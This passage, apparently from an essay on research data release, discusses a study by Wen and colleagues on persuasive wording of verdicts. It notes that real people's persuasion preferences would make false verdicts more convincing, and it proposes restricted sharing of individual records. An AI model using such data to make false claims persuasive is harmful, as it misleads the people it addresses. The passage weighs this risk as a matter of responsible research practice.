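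The balance would be different for data that a general model cannot produce. Wen and colleagues plan to replace their simulated readers with real people's preferences. A record of which wording persuades which kind of person would improve false verdicts as much as true ones, and nobody could obtain it by prompting a model. Researchers who collect such data could publish the verdicts and the overall results but share individual records only with people who explain how they plan to use them.
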